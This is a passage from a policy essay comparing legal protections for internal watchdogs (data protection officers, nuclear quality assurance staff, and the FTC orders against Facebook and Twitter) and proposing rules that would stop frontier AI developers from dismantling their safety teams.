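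Under the German rule, a company may have to continue employing its own officer even when an outside firm could do the work as well for less money. Some German legal scholars objected that this puts economic pressure on companies to keep whomever they first appoint.

#### Officers with a conflict of interest

Strong protection can also keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the job. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees in dealings with management. The company dismissed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of a state data protection authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union again accepted Germany's just-cause rule, but held that the rule must not protect an officer whose other duties prevent independent work. In particular, an officer may not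 decide why and how the company processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions.

In *Urteil vom 6. Juni 2023* (2023), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held that the two roles were incompatible and that the conflict justified the removal. The court decided a second case that day, about a public body in Saxony that had removed its officer in 2018. It rejected the employer's argument that the appointment had lapsed automatically when the GDPR took effect, partly because the officer's tasks were essentially the same under the old and new laws. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the employer had a good enough reason for the removal.

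The ban on conflicts of interest is a reasonable condition for job security. The employer gives up some control over the officer, who in return must stay out of the decisions under review. An executive in charge of both AI research and AI safety would struggle to meet a similar condition.

### Nuclear plants

American nuclear regulation protects the work of quality assurance staff more than their jobs. Appendix B to 10 CFR 50, a set of federal rules dating from 1970, requires that these staff have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems at nuclear plants, recommend solutions and check that they are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations."

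The rule lets an operator put its inspectors beside the engineers or in a separate department, provided that they keep this authority and have direct access to the managers they need. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over embedded safety teams, because an inspector can work on the shop floor without depending on the person responsible for finishing the job on time.

Under a related rule, an operator that wants to reduce the commitments in its quality assurance program must first submit the change to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval. The change counts as accepted if the NRC does not respond within 60 days. An operator may reorganize without approval if its inspectors keep their authority and independence. Of all the rules in the table, this one comes closest to requiring a regulator's approval before a company weakens a safety team.

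It has not prevented serious lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a quality assurance program under these rules, found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's operator investigated and blamed its own managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum that regulations required. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million.

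The wording may also change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026.

### The FTC's order against Facebook

The most detailed protection for internal watchdogs at a technology company came from Facebook's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order that forbade it to mislead users about privacy. The FTC later accused the company of breaking that order, for instance by misrepresenting how much control users had over the data that outside apps received. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept the terms of the *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The terms last at least 20 years and bind any company that takes over Facebook.

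#### How the consent requirements fit together

Facebook must appoint one or more compliance officers to run its privacy program, including its chief privacy officer for products. A committee of independent directors, the privacy committee, has to approve each appointment. If Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive and controlling shareholder, wanted to dismiss a compliance officer who kept raising objections, the order would put several obstacles in the way:

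1. The company can remove the officer from the post only if a majority of the privacy committee votes for it.
2. The board can change the committee's membership only on the recommendation of a second committee of independent directors, which handles nominations.
3. Shareholders can remove a committee member from the board for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of the votes. That is more than Zuckerberg controlled, as Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *In re Facebook, Inc*, pointed out for the FTC's majority.
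4. The same two-thirds rule applies if shareholders give another reason in order to get around the third obstacle.

Facebook had to write the two-thirds rule into its corporate charter and may not change it while the order lasts.

The order similarly protects an outside assessor, an independent professional who examines the privacy program every two years and reports to the FTC. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the privacy committee and the FTC must approve the choice, and Facebook cannot remove the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees. The assessor may not rely mainly on management's assurances. The assessor meets the committee without management present at least once a quarter.

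#### What reaches the committee and the FTC

The people who must consent to a compliance officer's dismissal need to know what the officer was objecting to, so the order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. For products with a material risk, it must write down the risks, the safeguards it chose and the known safeguards it rejected, with its reasons. The compliance officers summarize these reviews each quarter for Zuckerberg and the assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy.

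Every quarter, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC that the program complies with the order. Simons and colleagues explained that anyone who certifies falsely could personally face civil and criminal penalties. This gives a chief executive a more direct personal reason to want a competent privacy staff than any of the bank or platform rules described here does.

The three commissioners in the majority doubted that they could have won these terms in court. They had not alleged that Facebook's board structure was illegal, so a judge would probably not have ordered the company to change it. Facebook accepted the changes as part of a deal that also released the company and its officers from known claims. In a dissent published by the FTC (2019), Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the immunity for officers and directors "a giveaway" and warned that the advertising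 business behind the violations would continue. The settlement probably produced better governance than a trial would have, but it did not change the company's reasons for collecting data.

#### What the order has achieved

In May 2023 the FTC (2023) accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the order. It said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, which FTC staff considered a substantial risk to the public. *Round Three* (2023), a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, noted that the FTC had redacted the public document so heavily that it was unclear what the assessor had found. According to The Record, Meta called the allegations meritless and said it had spent more than $5.5 billion on privacy since 2019.

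If the FTC's account is right, the assessor's protection worked, because the assessor told the government about Meta's failings while being paid by Meta. The privacy program worked less well, and the FTC proposed giving the assessor far more power. Meta would have needed the assessor's written confirmation that the program had no material gaps before releasing any new or modified product. The legal commentary *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches."

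The proposal has been stuck in litigation over whether the FTC may rewrite the order, which shows that strengthening even a signed order can take a regulator years. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024) concluded that it may. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reported that in May 2025 an appeals court allowed Meta to challenge the proceeding in a federal district court. In April 2026 the government was still asking that court to let the proceeding go ahead, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

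The order also protects very few people. It required a committee vote to remove someone in the position of Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, but not to remove privacy and risk staff. In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 of those staff, according to press reports discussed in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti told employees that automation had reduced the need for some roles (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Meta still had to keep an effective program, so the FTC could have objected if the remaining staff could not run one. Automated checks may well handle routine reviews better than people do, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the results.

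Zuckerberg also kept enough votes to decide most board elections. The nominating committee must approve the board's candidates, but its members depend on those elections too. The order makes it hard to punish a director during a term but does much less to stop a controlling shareholder from favoring agreeable candidates.

### Twitter after the 2022 sale

Twitter's settlement with the FTC was weaker. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. The new order required a privacy and security program, a qualified employee to run it, and an outside assessment every two years, but Twitter could dismiss that employee without a committee's consent.

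Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and became its only director. About a week later he laid off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. By November 10 the heads of information security, privacy and compliance had all resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues in an internal message that engineers would have to certify their own compliance with the FTC's order.

The FTC expressed "deep concern" and sent the company many demands for information. House Republicans counted more than 350 and accused the agency of harassing Musk for political reasons. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court to end or change the order and to excuse Musk from testifying, but the court refused in November.

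In February 2024 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, reported the investigation's findings in a letter to Congress. Musk had told staff in December 2022 to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. Long-serving security employees worried that this would expose users' private data, so they looked up material for the writers instead of giving them direct access. Khan wrote that Musk's instruction would have violated the order and that the employees had prevented the violation.

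That is good evidence that experienced control staff are valuable, but the order did little to keep them in their jobs. Musk could lawfully have included the same people in the layoffs a month earlier. The FTC had not brought a public case over the staff cuts by the time Khan left office in January 2025.

Under a rule like Facebook's, Musk would have had to keep a committee of independent directors after the purchase, which could have refused to dismiss the compliance officers. But the committee could not have stopped the officers from resigning, or protected the engineers and analysts who worked for them. The GDPR had one small effect. The departing privacy chief had also been Twitter's data protection officer, and when Ireland's regulator asked about the vacancy, the company named an acting replacement.

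### Whether independent risk managers reduce risk

Most research on this question concerns banks, because they publish a lot about their executives and their losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They used the companies' public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each one's risk management was. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and among its five best-paid people. The index also included the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

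The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Who a chief risk officer reports to also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. This supports the rules that give a head of risk direct access to the board, though profitability in a crisis is only an indirect measure of how much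 risk a bank had taken.

Neither result proves that independence made the banks safer. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer would get credit for the board's caution. Banks may also appoint strong risk officers because they are taking on more risk, which would make the officers look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time. That removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, but not the effect of a new chief executive who changes both the bank's attitude to risk and its risk staff.

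Legal requirements are a better test because they force some banks to adopt a control function they had not chosen. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that did not, and found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

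Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that, among 157 large American banks, those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that later proved dangerous. They suggest that other managers watched their own risks less closely once someone else had that job. They also argue that many risk officers saw their task as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, which could mean taking more risk.

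These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk staff had, while the two less favorable studies mainly measured whether a bank had a risk officer or committee. A bank can meet a requirement to have a risk officer by appointing someone nobody has to listen to. But the favorable results may mostly reflect cautious banks choosing strong risk officers, and the Dodd-Frank study provides some support for that explanation.

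None of the four studies isolates the effect of requiring someone else's consent before management can remove a watchdog, as article 76(5) and the Facebook order do. The case for that protection still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on episodes such as the one at Twitter, where the outcome depended on which employees remained after the layoffs.

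## Proposals for a protected safety function in AI companies

California, New York and the European Union regulate developers of advanced AI models, but none of them prohibits a developer from closing its safety team. Some reformers want to strengthen a unit inside the company, while others would give the job to outsiders whom the company cannot reorganize.

### Internal audit and the three lines

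Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from a model that many large companies already use. The Three Lines Model, sometimes called the three lines of defense, comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors and divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

1. The people who build and release products manage the risks of their own work. At an AI company these are mostly researchers and engineers.
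2. Specialists in risk set policies, run checks and challenge the people who build the products. Most AI safety teams belong here.
3. Internal auditors check whether everyone else is managing risk properly, and report to the board.

An internal auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, but would not normally test a model for dangerous abilities. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could have asked whether the monitoring tools covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Auditors could not stop a company from breaking up its safety team, but they could tell the board that nobody was doing the team's work anymore.

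A company pays for its own internal audit, but under the profession's standards, the board approves the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but does not require the auditors to examine AI risks. At a company with no such obligation, the board could abolish the function at any time.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognize bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, such as how often to audit and whether to use employees or an outside firm. An outside firm may be more independent, but the company has to trust it with valuable secrets.

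### A safety officer or a spending minimum

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which carries forward the safety rules in the Great American AI Act draft, addresses this less directly. It would require an annual outside audit that assesses the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its safety framework, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit.

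Under all three proposals, the company would choose and pay the officer, and management could dismiss the officer at will. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, an honest auditor would point out if an officer had no staff or budget.

In the best-known proposal for minimum spending, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged AI companies and public funders in 2023 to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Companies were free to ignore this appeal. The FRONTIER Act sets no spending minimum, but it defines "AI-related development expenditures," which lawmakers could use to calculate one.

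Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a much broader measure, a federal charter that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If Congress made a working safety function a condition of renewal, a company that closed its safety team would risk losing its charter, a much heavier penalty than a fine.

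### Moving the check outside the company

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the nonprofit Fathom proposed that governments license private "independent verification organizations" to check AI developers. The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act both adopt the idea. Developers would choose and pay their own verifier from among those licensed. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI's director would grant the licenses, and the scheme would lapse after three years. The FRONTIER Act assigns licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and its section on verifiers has no expiry date.

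The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The process would work like this:

1. The verifier inspects the company's systems and unredacted records, interviews staff, and judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risks enough.
2. At least every six months, it sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
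3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
4. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the company to suspend the model.

A company could not escape this check by reorganizing its own staff, but the section on verifiers does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the developer ignored the verifier's warning about the problem.

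The government could also stall the scheme. The duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client. The Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, but an administration could still delay the duty indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as unsuitable. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary and could presumably dismiss them.

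The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that developers no longer choose their own. Fees from companies that opt in would pay for the work. Assigning auditors is a better answer to lenient auditing than the threat of losing a license, but an opt-in system lets the least cooperative companies stay out. The memo presents the clearinghouse partly as a response to *Trump v. Slaughter*, yet the President could probably dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders too.

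*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025, proposes that an independent nonprofit manage a common fund for assessors and set their qualifications. Neither the government nor any single developer would control the money. However, the companies could stop contributing, as Meta could with its Oversight Board.

CNBC reported that Anthropic is embedding evaluators from Accenture and paying for their work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI also supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

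| Proposal | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Company | Company's board | Company's board, unless a stock exchange requires it |
| Designated safety officer | Company | Management | Management can replace the officer; only lawmakers can end the duty |
| Spending minimum | Company or public funder | Nobody | Company or funder, because it is voluntary |
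| Verifiers, Great American draft | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | CAISI's director by revoking licenses; Congress by letting the law expire |
| Verifiers, FRONTIER Act | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Under Secretary by revoking licenses or granting none |
| Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Clearinghouse | A company by staying out; Congress by repeal |
| Common fund | Companies that contribute | Fund sets the qualifications | Companies that stop contributing |
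| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Outside evaluators still need people inside the company who can speak to them freely. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Whichever account is correct, a verifier with a legal right to interview staff will learn much less from people who are afraid to answer.

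### An illustrative rule for a large developer

The rule below is an illustration, not a bill that anyone has introduced. It would apply to developers above the FRONTIER Act's highest size threshold.

1. The company keeps a safety function that assesses every frontier model for catastrophic risks before the company releases it or uses it widely in its own work.
2. A committee of independent directors appoints the head of the function and sets the head's pay. The company may dismiss or reassign the head only if a majority of the committee agrees.
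3. The company gives a regulator 60 days' notice before it merges, splits or moves the function, or cuts its staff by more than 10% in a year. The notice names the people who will take over each task.
4. The company spends at least 2% of its AI development budget on the function and gives it at least 2% of its computing power.
5. The function has the same access to models, logs and incident reports as the teams that build the models.
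6. Anyone who works for the function, including a contractor, may report a serious risk or a breach of this rule to the regulator. The company may not punish them for it.

The regulator could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and ask a court to enforce the rule, as the Attorney General could under the FRONTIER Act. The spending minimum for the smallest company covered would be about $67 million a year, more than four times CAISI's 2026 budget. The 2% figure is arbitrary, and a real rule would need evidence about what adequate testing costs.

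#### The seven routes to closure

| Route | What the rule does | How a company could still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Abolish | Clause 1 forbids it | Keep a tiny office and give most of the work to a friendly contractor |
| 2. Merge or rename | Clause 3 requires notice of a merger | Wait 60 days, then put the function under the head of research |
| 3. Narrow the mandate | Clause 1 covers every frontier model | Define "catastrophic risks" narrowly |
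| 4. Dismiss the leader | Clause 2 requires the committee's consent | Make the job unpleasant until the head resigns, then leave it vacant |
| 5. Withhold money | Clause 4 sets a minimum | Count ordinary security work as safety spending |
| 6. Lay off or reassign staff | Clause 3 requires notice of large cuts | Cut 9% every year |
| 7. Cut off access | Clause 5 guarantees it | Provide access too late to finish the tests |

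The rule works best against abolition and the dismissal of the head, because a regulator can easily detect both. Lawmakers could close some of the gaps with more precise wording, such as a ban on major releases once the head's post has been empty for 90 days. This would give the company a strong reason to fill the post.

They would find it harder to guarantee that the directors are independent. A founder who controls board elections, as at Facebook, could favor agreeable candidates. The rule could at least exclude executives and the heads of the company's large customers.

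#### Splitting one team among several departments

Suppose a developer has a safety function with a head, two assistants and 40 specialists. Management moves 15 biologists to the health products department, 15 hacking experts to the security department and the other ten to research. The head keeps the title and the two assistants. The company says it still has a safety function, which now "coordinates" the specialists' work.

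Clause 2 does not help, because the company has not removed the head. The company can easily evade clause 4 by counting the 40 salaries as spending on the function. Clause 5 still gives the head access to the models, but two assistants cannot do much with that access. A biologist who wants to report a problem under clause 6 may no longer work for the function. SB 53's whistleblower protection has the same weakness.

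Clause 3 works better because it gives the regulator 60 days' notice of the plan and a list of who will do what. In the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, officials would have learned from such a notice what was changing before the Financial Times reported it. But the regulator cannot veto the plan, and would have to persuade a court that a team of three people, none of them specialists, is not the safety function that clause 1 requires. The company might well win, because clause 1 does not specify who must carry out the assessments.

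One more clause would close most of these gaps:

7. Only the head may assign safety work to the function's staff, evaluate them or set their pay, wherever in the company they sit. Only spending that the head controls counts toward the minimum.

The biologists could then move to the health department's offices, but they would still work for the head of safety. American nuclear rules treat quality inspectors similarly. To give the health department control of the biologists, management would have to replace them within the function or break the spending rule. Clause 6 should also cover former members of the function.

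The extra clause would not help if the head of the safety function preferred to please management. In that case, only the committee, the regulator or a brave employee could act.

### Objections to protecting a safety function

#### A bad team could become permanent

The head of a protected function may be incompetent, needlessly cautious or too close to the people who build the models. The illustrative rule limits this danger because removing the head requires the committee's consent but no particular reason. The directors could remove a head because they had lost confidence in that person, whereas German law requires just cause to dismiss a company's data protection officer. The head could still dismiss weak staff.

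Directors might still keep a mediocre safety head for years because firing one attracts bad publicity. A renewable five-year term would help by making the committee decide whether to reappoint the head. Even so, the rule would leave some companies with a worse head than management would have picked.

#### The function could become a box-ticking exercise

A company could satisfy every clause and produce long reports that nobody acts on. This is a serious worry because the evidence on bank risk officers is mixed. The tests are also weak. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who doubts that test results reveal much about how a model behaves in other settings. A safety function could therefore run every required test on time and still miss the main danger.

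Rules about a company's organization can make warnings harder to ignore, though they cannot improve the science of testing. If management released a model against the advice of the head of safety, it could be required to explain its reasons in writing to the committee and the regulator. The regulator could then see how often the company overruled its safety staff, which would be more informative than the length of their reports.

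#### The organization chart would freeze

AI companies reorganize often, sometimes for good reasons, and 60 days is a long time in this industry. A company that discovers a serious security problem may need to move its experts the same afternoon. The rule should let companies move staff immediately in an emergency and notify the regulator within a few days.

With clause 7, the rule protects the head's authority over staff and budget but does not restrict the rest of the company's structure. A company could embed its safety specialists in other teams, bring them back together a year later, and rename the function each time. It would have to explain the larger changes in advance, which is inconvenient, but it could still make them.

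#### Smaller firms could not afford it

A start-up with 50 employees could not reasonably maintain a committee of independent directors and a separate testing staff. The trade group leader Matt Schruers argued that rules that differ among states are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The size threshold addresses most of this objection, since a company that spends billions of dollars on AI development can afford to comply.

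If dangerous models become cheap to build, a small company could have one and still fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so such a company would stay exempt from the strictest duties until Congress acted. Smaller developers could reasonably follow clause 6 alone, because letting employees report a danger takes few resources.

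#### The law should regulate results

Fathom (2026) argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. It would instead set one public standard, adequate reduction of catastrophic risk, and let competing verifiers work out how to measure it. On this view, a company that keeps its models safe should be free to organize its staff however it likes.

Regulating only results would be the better approach if regulators could observe them. They can count car crashes, but an AI company may go years without a catastrophe through luck. The FRONTIER Act treats risk reduction as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can yet measure either with much confidence. Until someone can, it makes sense to also regulate some of the conditions for good judgment, including whether safety staff have access to the models and can object without losing their jobs.

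A licensed verifier and a protected internal function would also support each other. The verifier could check whether the function's head really controls its staff and budget, and the staff could tell the verifier where to look.

### Federal preemption of state law

If Congress does nothing, a state could adopt the illustrative rule, but Congress can override (preempt) state laws. The Great American draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this turned a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

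The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the clause's targets. California's two new laws on outside verifiers, which Newsom signed in September 2026, could also be at risk.

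Part of the illustrative rule would survive, but clause 3 probably would not, because it requires developers to disclose to a state how they manage catastrophic risks. The spending minimum, access to models and the committee's control over the head concern the company's internal organization, which the bill does not list. A state could also defend clause 6, because it covers reports by employees, not the developer. Without clause 3, a state would lose its advance warning of a split like the one described above.

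Company law would also be an obstacle to state rules. American courts usually let the state where a company is incorporated govern the relationship between its directors and officers. If California limited who could dismiss an officer of a Delaware corporation, the company could sue on that ground. Delaware could pass the rule itself, but it earns a lot of money from incorporations and would worry about companies leaving.

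There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since AI models are easily used across state lines and a developer has only one safety staff. But if Congress overrides state law without enacting its own protections for that staff, companies will have fewer obligations than before. Trahan's November revisions, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), would preserve stricter state laws and probably leave the whole illustrative rule in place.

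President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor a federal agency can erase state law this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The task force can still make a new state rule expensive to defend by suing over it.

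States could also act through procurement. Even the original FRONTIER Act would preserve their right to set rules for the AI systems that their own governments buy. A large state could refuse to buy from any developer without a protected safety function. The developer would then have to choose between the state's contracts and its freedom to reorganize.
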